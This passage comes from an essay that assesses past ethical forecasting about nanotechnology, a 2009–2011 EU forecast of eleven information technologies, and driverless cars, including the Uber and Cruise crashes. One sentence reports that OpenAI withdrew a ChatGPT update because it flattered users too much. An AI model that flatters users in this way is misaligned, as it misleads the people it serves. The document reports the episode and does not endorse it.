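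In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors had similarly suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip answered that this comparison leaves out what else the ethicists could have done with their time.

Both sides are partly right. Suppose a future machine has one chance in 1,000 of harming ten million people, while an existing implant has an even chance of harming 10,000. Expected harm alone would favour work on the machine, at 10,000 people against 5,000 for the implant, but an ethicist can do little about a machine that nobody has designed. If a year's work would prevent 1 per cent of the harm from the machine or 20 per cent of the harm from the implant, it would spare 100 people in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Roache wants ethicists to work where they achieve the most, so her principle favours work on the implant.

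The example also depends on knowing the probabilities. Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004) that too little was known about the more hypothetical dangers of nanotechnology for anyone to give them meaningful probabilities. If the chance of disaster might be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the expected harm from the machine might be 10,000 people or 100. So although Roache's principle is sound, it may not tell an ethicist what to work on next.

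Supporters of early work have two further answers. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña 2022) takes up Grunwald's argument that it is hard to tell early on which technologies and problems will matter, so some exploration is necessary before anyone can set priorities. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on the history of environmental ethics, adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

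Nordmann also treats attention as a fixed quantity, which is doubtful. Congress funded the study of nanotechnology and society partly because its members expected great changes. If they had expected less, they might have spent less on ethics overall. A philosopher who stopped writing about immortality would not necessarily have started writing about deep-brain stimulation.

### Lending credibility to promises

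Nordmann's most original premise is that ethical debate makes an imagined future more believable, even when the participants condemn that future. A committee that discusses who should have access to brain enhancement appears to confirm that it is coming. Nordmann and Rip thought this explained why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study.

Nordmann's evidence came mostly from texts. A Guardian article, for example, predicted that within 30 years people would routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements. It called this prediction "anything but" far-fetched because many people were debating it. Nordmann complained that the newspaper offered no assessment by brain scientists or medical researchers.

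Ethicists had their own reasons to join in the speculation. Nordmann and Rip described a market for nanoethics with an oversupply of speculation. Shelley-Egan and De Jong note that ethicists and social scientists have many incentives to stress how new a technology is, including the need for funding. Shelley-Egan worked on DEEPEN, so this is partly an insider's judgement.

Roache set the credibility premise aside because she did not think it made a compelling case against speculation by itself. Urueña takes it more seriously, conceding that almost any exercise about the future makes some assumptions look more solid than they are. Like TechEthos, he would counter this by comparing contrasting futures and questioning their promoters. Nordmann recommended something similar in 2007, which he called "vision assessment", in which ethicists examine a promise as a present-day claim on money and attention.

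Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to ask how credible the promises about nanotechnology were before discussing their consequences, and to hold scientists, journalists and university press offices responsible for how they described the technology. They also advised ethicists to stop discussing "nanotechnology" as a whole, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions. An ethicist could follow all of this advice and still practise anticipatory ethics.

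### The attack on anticipation itself

In 2014 Nordmann went further, arguing in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that good preparation does not require even tentative knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers watch for children running after a ball, because these things can happen in the world they already know. Nordmann calls such events the future in a trivial sense and does not object to anticipating them. Rising sea levels also count, because they continue a present trend.

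He objects to anticipating a world that new technology has transformed. People in that world will have grown used to the technology, and their values will have changed along with it. He says it is paternalistic for ethicists to judge that world for them by today's values. Ethicists also cannot know how society will develop in the meantime. He therefore considers it incoherent to prepare for the loss of privacy that mind-reading machines would bring. He also thinks such exercises encourage the illusion that someone can control history, and distract people from present concerns. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they expected the future energy supply to depend on the latest science.

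The charge of paternalism applies to some values more than others. People who have grown up with implants may care less about mental privacy, but they will probably still want to avoid cancer. Even if we refuse to judge, the decisions engineers make now will limit the choices of future generations. David Guston, who led the centre at Arizona State, warned that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices.

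The example of fracking does not support Nordmann's argument much. To foresee its spread, an assessor would have had to ask what would happen if an old technique became cheap and widespread, which is a question about the future. The case supports looking for future problems in familiar technologies as well as new ones.

Urueña replies that Nordmann has attacked only one kind of anticipation. He distinguishes four: predicting what is likely, planning for or against a chosen future, exploring several possible futures, and criticising the visions others promote, which is known as vision assessment. Nordmann's objections are strongest against prediction, which Urueña says most advocates of responsible innovation have already rejected. Planners may also fall into the illusion of control, but exploring several futures reminds people that events could turn out differently. Urueña answers the charge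 of distraction by observing that someone who thinks only about the past or the present can miss things too. He also counts vision assessment as anticipation, so by his definition Nordmann practises anticipation himself.

This is a good defence of exploring and criticising visions, but it gives little support to Brey's method, which depends on forecasts of likely products and uses. Brey and anyone else who assigns probabilities must answer Nordmann by showing that their forecasts are good enough to use. Nordmann's division between trivial and transformed futures does not settle this question, because a technology can move from one to the other in small steps, as brain implants have done.

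### What became of the machines and implants

Nobody has built a molecular factory. One of the conditionals that Nordmann quotes put molecular manufacturing 20 to 50 years away. That period begins in 2027, so it is too early to call the warning a false alarm. The US National Cancer Institute had planned to "eliminate suffering and death from cancer" by 2015 with the help of nanotechnology, but cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year. Radical life extension has not been achieved either. Brey judged in *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that nanotechnology and neurotechnology had advanced significantly but had been less transformative than people expected.

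Brain implants came closer to the forecasts. In 2023 two research groups in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's date of 2020 was wrong, but so was Nordmann's claim that no existing trend led towards this kind of communication. He was right to distinguish finding a thought in the brain from decoding the brain's instructions to the muscles used in speech, which is much easier and is what these devices did.

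Even that distinction has since become less clear. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded some sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying. To stop the device from revealing private thoughts, they tested a password that the user had to think of before it would start decoding. The volunteers had agreed to brain surgery and hours of training, so this was far from the secret mind-reading some ethicists had feared. But the engineers did face a question of mental privacy, eleven years after Nordmann called it incoherent to anticipate one.

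His judgement of AI has held up less well. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, because nobody could safely rule it out. Nordmann treated this as a demand to study the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Bostrom's advice looks sensible given what AI agents can already do, 24 years before that date. AI also developed by a less exotic route than Congress had imagined. It runs on ever smaller semiconductors, which Nordmann and Rip had listed among the ordinary developments that deserved separate study.

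### What became of the materials

The products already on sale posed a more immediate problem. In 2002 Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnologist at Rice University, reported that her team had found no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials. Researchers published dozens over the next few years, including one suggesting that buckyballs, which are hollow carbon molecules, could cause brain damage in fish. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a full safety assessment of nanoparticles before companies used them in products.

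Existing laws were a poor fit for the new materials. The New Atlantis describes a Samsung washing machine that released silver ions to kill bacteria. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate the machine as a pesticide because Samsung advertised this effect. Samsung could have avoided the rule by changing its advertisements, without changing the machine.

Later research confirmed some of the concern. In 2008 scientists found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation and lesions in mice similar to those caused by asbestos. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. The European Union has required the word "nano" in the ingredient lists of cosmetics since 2013 and of food since the end of 2014. Since 2020 it has also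 required chemical companies to supply specific safety information about nanomaterials. No wave of illness like the one from asbestos has been reported, although asbestos takes decades to cause cancer. It is not known how much harm the early warnings prevented.

Ethicists had discussed these risks. Some who wanted a separate field of nanoethics gave the safety of nanomaterials as a reason, and Shelley-Egan and De Jong report that early ethical debate often concerned people's willingness to accept the risks of nanoparticles. Ferrari (2010) found that many authors described the ethical issues in terms of risks and benefits. In 2007 The New Atlantis saw a broad consensus forming on only one issue, safety.

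But much of the detailed work came from toxicologists, environmental groups and lawyers. *Social impacts of nanotechnology*, an ethicist's survey, identifies environmental, health and safety concerns as the most pressing reason for regulation, then leaves them outside its scope and refers the reader to specialists. This may have been a reasonable division of labour, since a philosopher has little to add to a toxicology study. But decisions about how much evidence to require before a product is sold, and who should bear the risk in the meantime, are ethical as well as scientific.

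Perhaps the most important nanomaterial so far is the fatty particle that carries the genetic instructions in the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines. Rich countries received most of the early doses. This seems to fit ethicists' earlier warnings of a "nano-divide" between those with access to nanotechnology and those without, but the warnings were too vague for a health minister in 2007 to conclude from them that the country should prepare for a vaccine shortage.

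### How Nordmann's premises fared

The failed forecasts support Nordmann's warning against treating a possibility as a fact. Anyone who had reorganised an economy for molecular abundance, or planned a health service around the end of cancer, would have made an expensive mistake. But treating the possibility as a fact would have been bad reasoning even if the machines had been built. Nordmann's own confidence about what was incredible proved unreliable, which is a reason to estimate how likely a remote possibility is instead of dismissing it.

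The evidence is mixed on whether imagined futures displaced present problems. Toxicity received attention from the beginning, which led to regulation. The neglect of deep-brain stimulation and remote monitoring suggests that some problems were displaced, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Nordmann and Rip, who were describing only nanoethics, while specialists in neuroethics were already studying technologies for the brain.

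Testing the premise that attention is scarce would require evidence of how ethicists spent their time and what they would otherwise have studied, which the outcome does not provide. The outcome also does not refute Roache, since a disaster can be worth preparing for even if it does not occur.

The credibility premise also remains untested. The visions and the ethical debates grew together, and the same public enthusiasm could have produced both. A researcher could test the premise by giving one group a description of a technology and another group the same description followed by an ethical debate, then asking both groups how likely the technology is. If the second group gave higher estimates, Nordmann would have evidence that anticipatory ethics does some harm, which assessors would have to weigh against the value of their warnings.

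## An EU forecast of eleven technologies, 2009 to 2011

ETICA, the EU project from which Brey took parts of his method, is easier to score than the debate about nanotechnology, because its researchers ranked a short list of technologies and gave a forecast period. From April 2009 to May 2011, philosophers, social scientists and technologists from several European countries asked which information and communication technologies would become socially and economically important in the next 10 to 15 years, what moral issues they would raise, and how governments should respond. Counting from the end of the project, the 15 years ended in May 2026.

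The researchers chose this period because they thought a technology usually takes about that long to go from early research to wide use. If so, the technologies that mattered in the early 2020s were already in laboratories in 2010, and someone who read enough research plans could find them.

### Choosing the eleven

At this stage the researchers collected other people's forecasts instead of making their own. Bernd Carsten Stahl, the computer ethicist who coordinated the project, describes the procedure in *What Does the Future Hold?* (2011). The team analysed 27 documents. It used government and funding documents, such as national research strategies and EU calls for proposals, to gauge what scientists would have money to work on, and publications by research institutions to gauge what they were already working on. The team stopped when further documents yielded nothing new.

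This produced 107 technologies and 70 applications, with many overlaps. To shorten the list, the team defined a technology as a high-level system that affects how people interact with the world. Sensors, networks and algorithms did not qualify by themselves, but they could be parts of ambient intelligence, the vision of hidden, responsive computers that Brey also used as an example. The team dropped entries that looked like mere applications or implied no particular view of people and their place in the world, which left eleven technologies. The team then checked the list with focus groups of users, a survey of technology project leaders, and a comparison with lists from futures research.

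The project's researchers may have had some of the technologies in mind from the start. *VTT*, a short article about the Finnish research institute of that name, said the project would probably find emerging technologies around concepts such as ambient intelligence, autonomous systems and emotional computing. All three appear on the final list in some form.

### Finding and ranking the issues

A team at Delft University of Technology looked for moral issues in the academic literature on computer and information ethics. They used software to map which terms appeared close together, then read the relevant texts. They counted as an ethical issue anything the literature described as one, rather than applying a moral theory of their own. Stahl reports in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs* that privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security came up repeatedly. Less familiar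 issues included persuasion and coercion, liability, unequal access, and changes in how people see themselves.

Four groups then evaluated the results, according to ETICA's *Final Report Summary*. Technology assessors asked how soon each technology would come into use and how likely it was to cause controversy. Lawyers in Budapest searched EU law and found that it barely reflected the new technologies. Gender scholars in Łódź reviewed more than 100 publications. Two ethicists, Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg, compared the technologies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the opinions of official ethics committees. They judged ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics and robotics very likely to become ethical issues because of their bearing on human dignity. They gave AI, affective computing, bioelectronics and virtual reality the lower rating of "high".

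After a workshop with experts, the project produced a joint ranking based on how likely each technology was to come into existence and to raise ethical debate. Ambient intelligence came first, and AI tied for fourth with robotics and affective computing, ahead of neuroelectronics. Both ambient intelligence and neuroelectronics ranked above AI on the ethicists' list, which gave less weight to whether a technology would arrive.

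### The eleven technologies in 2026

The table compares the project's expectations with what happened. Many of the issues come from *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*, in which Stahl and Flick summarise the project's analysis of eight of the technologies.

| Technology | Joint rank (ethicists' rating) | What the researchers wrote | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient intelligence | 1 (very high) | Invisible, connected devices would adapt to each user and act unasked | Smart speakers and cameras are common, but homes that anticipate people's wishes are not. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over children's voice recordings. Privacy was a hit; the rank was too high |
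| Virtual and augmented reality | 2 (high) | Addiction, escapism, motion sickness, virtual violence and abuse | Headsets remain a niche product, mainly for games. Users have reported harassment in virtual worlds. Some hits; the rank was too high |
| Future internet: connected objects and data that machines can interpret | 3 (no rating) | Privacy, unequal access, rising energy use | Billions of objects are online, and energy use by data centres is a public dispute. Mostly hits |
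| Robotics | 4, shared (very high) | Mobile robots would gather private data and take jobs; liability would be unclear | Robots are common in factories and warehouses, rare as companions. In 2020 private pictures from test robot vacuum cleaners leaked online. Privacy was a hit |
| Artificial intelligence | 4, shared (high) | Exaggerated promises had already led to two "winters" | More than a billion people use AI, and it has become part of most other technologies on the list. The rank was too low |
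| Affective computing: machines that recognise or simulate emotions | 4, shared (high) | Manipulation, databases of emotions, users who expect too much understanding | Since 2025 the EU has banned most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Mostly hits |
| Neuroelectronics: electronics connected to the brain and nerves | 5, shared (very high) | Consent, altered autonomy, punishment for "criminal thoughts" | Deep-brain stimulation is an established treatment, but few people have implants that decode brain activity. Punishment for thoughts was a false alarm within the period |
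| Bioelectronics: electronics joined to living tissue | 5, shared (high) | Safety, consent, use in children, unequal access | Glucose sensors and heart implants are common in medicine; enhancement of healthy people is not. Mixed |
| Human-machine symbiosis | 5, shared (very high) | A threat to human dignity | Too vague to score: smartphones might count, and implants in healthy people are rare |
| Cloud computing | 6 (no rating) | Doubtful importance; loss of control, monopolies, customers unable to leave | Cloud computing is the normal way to run online services. Since 2025 EU law has required providers to let customers switch. The issues were hits; the rank was far too low |
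| Quantum computing | 7 (no rating) | Would probably not mature in the period; might break encryption | Still largely experimental. The US published its first replacement encryption standards in 2024. The timing was correct |

A lenient scorer could say that seven of the eleven technologies became important: ambient intelligence, the future internet, robotics, AI, affective computing, bioelectronics and cloud computing. That would be a precision of 64 per cent for forecasting technologies, not ethical issues. But Stahl wrote in 2011 that most of the eleven already had some social presence, so a list of topics from a 2010 technology magazine might have scored about as well.

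The clearest error of judgement was about cloud computing. The evaluators doubted its "true importance" because it repackaged ideas that were already some years old, such as moving software from people's desktops to central computers. They reasonably asked whether it would become widespread or stay limited to certain uses and users, but the age of an idea is poor evidence of how far it will spread once it becomes cheap and convenient. The ethical analysis was better, and identified the loss of control over data, the risk of monopoly, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many parties. A company that acted on that analysis in 2011 would have insisted on being able to move its data.

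The evaluators advised watching quantum computing and cloud computing closely before choosing topics for ethical study. This was good advice for quantum computing, which had no practical applications, but poor advice for cloud computing, which companies had been selling for several years.

The technology assessors mentioned AI's "winters", the periods when funding and interest collapsed, to warn that hype can distract people from the promising core of a technology, rather than to dismiss AI. They still didn't foresee how much would develop from that core. In 2012, the year after ETICA ended, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investment in machine learning rose quickly.

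The researchers also noticed that most of their eleven technologies could be treated as parts of ambient intelligence. AI would have been a better choice of unifying technology. In 2022 the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, which had co-hosted ETICA's final event, published a briefing that covers several of the same subjects as ETICA but puts AI at the centre. The briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Ethical and societal challenges of the approaching technological storm*, describes digital technologies as evolving towards an "artificial intelligence-driven internet of robotic and bionano things".

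Some of the other technologies developed more slowly than the researchers expected. In *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework*, Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2023) describe TechEthos as a project on "new and emerging technologies". Its three subjects included neurotechnology and extended reality, both of which ETICA had listed a dozen years earlier.

Affective computing was perhaps the project's best result, although the technology developed differently than expected. Stahl mainly describes machines that sense a person's face, voice, posture or heart rate. Companies did sell such systems, and the EU restricted them, but many people now confide in chatbots that respond mainly to their words. In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar describe users forming emotional attachments to digital devices. ETICA's warning that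 people would expect too much of a machine that seemed to understand them also applies to chatbots, because it did not depend on how the machine detected emotions.

### Why published views misled the project

Brey called ETICA possibly the most elaborate approach to the ethics of emerging technology so far, but made three criticisms of it. He doubted that it was based on futures studies, since many of its sources were government papers or articles from ethics and computer science journals that used no forecasting method. He also rejected its assumption that the overall discussion of future technologies gives as good an understanding of the future as anyone can achieve. He thought the researchers should have assessed the predictions critically before building on them, although he granted that they did some independent checking. Finally, he found that they dealt mostly with generic issues and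 described few particular products or uses. Their analysis of robotics, for example, considered only a few types of robot in detail.

The record supports the second criticism most strongly. ETICA's researchers argued that experts and policymakers together had "a high degree of power to render their vision a reality". Ambient intelligence shows the limits of that power. Advisers to the European Commission had promoted it since about 2001, so a search of European funding documents was bound to find it, whether or not people wanted to live with it. A 2011 discussion paper by Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, listed in Lancaster University's *Research and Summary Notes*, was titled "Ambient Intelligence: a narrative in search of users". Stahl himself criticised the documents for portraying people as predictable users with consistent needs and for generally ignoring the possibility that anyone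 would reject or resist a technology, but the ranking still put ambient intelligence first.

The documents could also miss a technology entirely. An anonymous programmer launched Bitcoin in January 2009, three months before ETICA began. Cryptocurrencies later enabled large frauds and ransom payments to hackers, and used as much electricity as some countries. ETICA's list of eleven technologies does not include them, which is a fairly clear miss. Research strategies and institute reports were unlikely to mention a currency that its inventor had announced on a mailing list.

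The search for moral issues had the same weakness. For quantum computing and bioelectronics, the Delft team found almost no relevant articles in the ethics literature, and therefore almost no issues. This result reflected how little ethicists had written about these technologies and gave policymakers very little information about the harm they might do. Cryptographers had known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. ETICA's analysis mentions this danger, but only as something people sometimes speculated about.

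The evaluations might have corrected these gaps, but they also relied heavily on existing texts. The gender scholars said it was hard to estimate the effects of neuroelectronics and quantum computing because so little had been written about gender and either technology. The ethicists relied on the opinions of official committees. This may help explain why they rated neuroelectronics highly, since the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, had published an opinion on implants in 2005 that Capurro helped to write. Agreement among four evaluations that draw on overlapping literature is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones.

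Some errors occurred even though relevant literature existed. The gender scholars concluded that AI, affective computing and several other technologies could improve equality between men and women at work. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it marked down women's applications. Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit of face recognition the same year. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already analysed bias in computer systems in 1996. Stahl's list of issues, which he says is not comprehensive, includes unequal access to technology but not discrimination by the technology itself.

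The forecast is harder to score on social media, recommendation systems and machine-written text. None is among the eleven technologies, and neither the project's final summary nor Stahl and Flick's account discusses the harm they might do. The researchers knew about privacy disputes on social networks and regarded them as an existing problem. Their warnings about persuasion also cover part of what people later disliked about social media feeds. The project's detailed treatment of AI is in a separate *Normative Issues Report*, so the omission from the shorter accounts does not prove that the researchers overlooked these subjects. But a policymaker who read only the summary and its recommendations would not have learned to prepare for these technologies.

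The project's definition of a technology probably made such omissions more likely. A program that chooses which posts people see is an application, and the team deliberately removed applications from its list. This supports Brey's third criticism, and a summer school in Sweden in August 2010 provides some further evidence for it. The organisers asked participants to identify issues themselves, using ETICA's descriptions of the technologies. Stahl and Flick report that the participants talked mostly about the examples of use, while the project's analysts had started from general features.

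The participants worried that games companies could use players' emotions to find the most addictive parts of a game, and that people might get used to obsequious robots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The participants also asked whether quantum computers might make teleportation possible, and discussed people living in virtual reality without knowing it while someone farmed them for resources. Thinking about particular uses produced more specific warnings but also more far-fetched ones, and someone would still have had to sort them.

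Stahl's chapter *Ethical Issues of AI* (2021) presents findings from SHERPA, a later project that instead used case studies and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Case studies can reveal problems that nobody has written about yet, but only where someone is already using the technology.

### The project's defence

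ETICA's researchers anticipated most of these objections. They wrote that any of their predictions might be wrong and that they might have missed the most important technologies and issues. They claimed only that their findings were "well-grounded and reasonable to discuss". They thought a society is better off considering possible problems, even with limited knowledge, than waiting for them to arrive. Stahl and Flick add that foresight aims to outline several possible futures, so that people can choose among them and influence which one occurs.

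This defence is a good answer to anyone who expected certainty. Several of the warnings, including those about cloud providers and emotion recognition, were worth discussing in 2011 whatever happened later. The defence works less well for the ranking, which was explicitly based on likelihood. Stahl wrote that the ranking would allow people to prioritise "activities and policies". A funding body that followed it would have studied virtual reality before AI and left cloud computing almost until last. If researchers offer a ranking to guide spending, others can fairly judge it by whether the money would have gone to the right places.

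The defence also implies that the project should be judged by whether it improved public debate. The researchers presented their findings at the European Parliament and to the European Group on Ethics. They recommended ethical impact assessments for new information technologies, a public observatory to collect research and give early warnings, and a forum for citizens, companies and officials. They moved their material to a wiki as a first step towards the observatory. According to ETICA's website, many of the results went into a British project on responsible research in computing. The presentations and the British project show that other researchers and officials heard about the work. The project's final summary was written as the work ended, too early to report any law or product that changed because of it.

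## Driverless cars and the choice of whom to hit

ETICA's researchers studied eleven technologies, whereas the ethics of driverless cars became famous for one question: whom should the car hit if a crash is unavoidable? Philosophers, psychologists and journalists debated it for years before the cars carried the public. Investigators have since examined two serious crashes in detail, and neither involved such a choice.

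The question is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is about to kill five workers, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. A human driver in a similar emergency has to react instantly, so nobody expects a considered judgement. A driverless car follows software that a company prepared beforehand, so the company may have already made the choice, deliberately or by accident. In 2016 the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues reported that most people they surveyed approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers.

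### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon's group also helped build a website, the Moral Machine, to find out what people around the world wanted driverless cars to do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018).

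Each screen showed a driverless car about to kill one of two groups, and the visitor chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The software varied nine things: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session contained 13 of about 26 million possible scenarios.

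Mixing the factors allowed the researchers to estimate how much each one mattered by itself. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors chose the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women, athletic people and high-status people were weaker.

The answers varied by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

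The visitors had chosen to take part and did not represent their countries, so Awad and colleagues advised policymakers not to treat the results as decisive. The website's format may also have created some of the preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people seemed to want unequal treatment because the website made them choose between two kinds of victim. When they gave people the option of having the car ignore such differences, most chose it.

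### Germany's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission that included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, which conflicts with the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young. Rule 9 also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

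The commission explained this distinction by comparing cars with vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and getting vaccinated lowers each person's overall risk. Programming a car to minimise injuries could be acceptable for the same reason, if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

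Most of the rules don't address the choice of whom to hit. Under Rule 5, engineers should prevent dilemmas, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. Other rules require records of whether the human or the system was in control, designs that almost never hand control to a driver abruptly, and public information about the technology. Only one of the commission's five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm. Armin Grunwald, who had defended speculation about nanotechnology as explorative philosophy, led the group on how people and automated cars interact.

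The commission had some influence. Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017) reported that the ministry had promised to enforce the guidelines. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles includes the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

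| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle and expected her to stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | It switched to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It switched back to "bicycle", recognised that a collision was imminent, and held off braking for one second |
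| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them. Uber had deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency.

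The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's safety practices as a contributing factor.

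Uber had originally put two people in each car. It removed the second about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

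Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing driverless cars. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### The Cruise crash and the missing sentence

By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but it hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and almost immediately began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

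The car was carrying out a manoeuvre that its designers meant to be safe. Rule 19 of the German commission had similarly asked that a car in an emergency reach a "safe condition" without human help. But a car cannot do this safely if it has not detected that someone is underneath it. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote assistants, who connected within five seconds, while it was already moving. He thinks Cruise had removed human supervisors from its cars too early.

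Cruise's dealings with regulators caused it further trouble. When it met them the day after the crash, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems prevented the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report and out of another report ten days after the crash. California's vehicle regulator also said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging, and suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

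According to Cruise's summary, a law firm it hired found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the meetings. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The finding also covers only what employees said aloud. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false written record to influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Under a separate agreement with NHTSA, it paid $1.5 million and added missing details to four earlier crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

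### How safe the taxis have become

Waymo, Google's sister company, has a much better record. A 2025 study by its researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is good evidence that the cars prevent injuries, but the distance is too short for a firm comparison of deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would be expected to cause only one or two deaths over that distance.

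Problems still occur in ordinary traffic. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said the car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before impact.

The safety figures also depend on what companies disclose. Waymo's comparisons use the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, under the same order that Cruise violated. If companies left out serious details, nobody could tell from these reports whether the taxis do less harm than human drivers, which is the German commission's condition for licensing.

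### Who warned about supervision

Psychologists had identified the problem of inattentive supervisors long before the Tempe crash. The NTSB cites research from 1982 showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Supervisors therefore become less reliable as the software improves. The board had already found in 2017 that a driver's overreliance on automation contributed to a fatal Tesla crash in Florida.

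In 2015 the ethicists Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin questioned whether it was fair to blame users of automated cars for failing to intervene if they never had a real chance to. Nida-Rümelin later spoke to the German commission, which published its rule against abrupt handovers nine months before Herzberg's death. The rule was written for finished cars, not tests, but it was a sound warning about relying on a person to take over at the last moment.

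The engineer Mary Cummings warned a US Senate committee in March 2016 that driverless cars were not ready for wide use and needed more rigorous testing. The same year, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Companies could not complete that much testing before putting the cars on the road.

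The warnings about disclosure were less specific. The German commission wanted an independent public body to study accidents and wanted the public to be properly informed, but it did not discuss what to do if a company left the worst part of a crash out of its report. At best, the early literature partly anticipated this problem.

### What the dilemma can and cannot clarify

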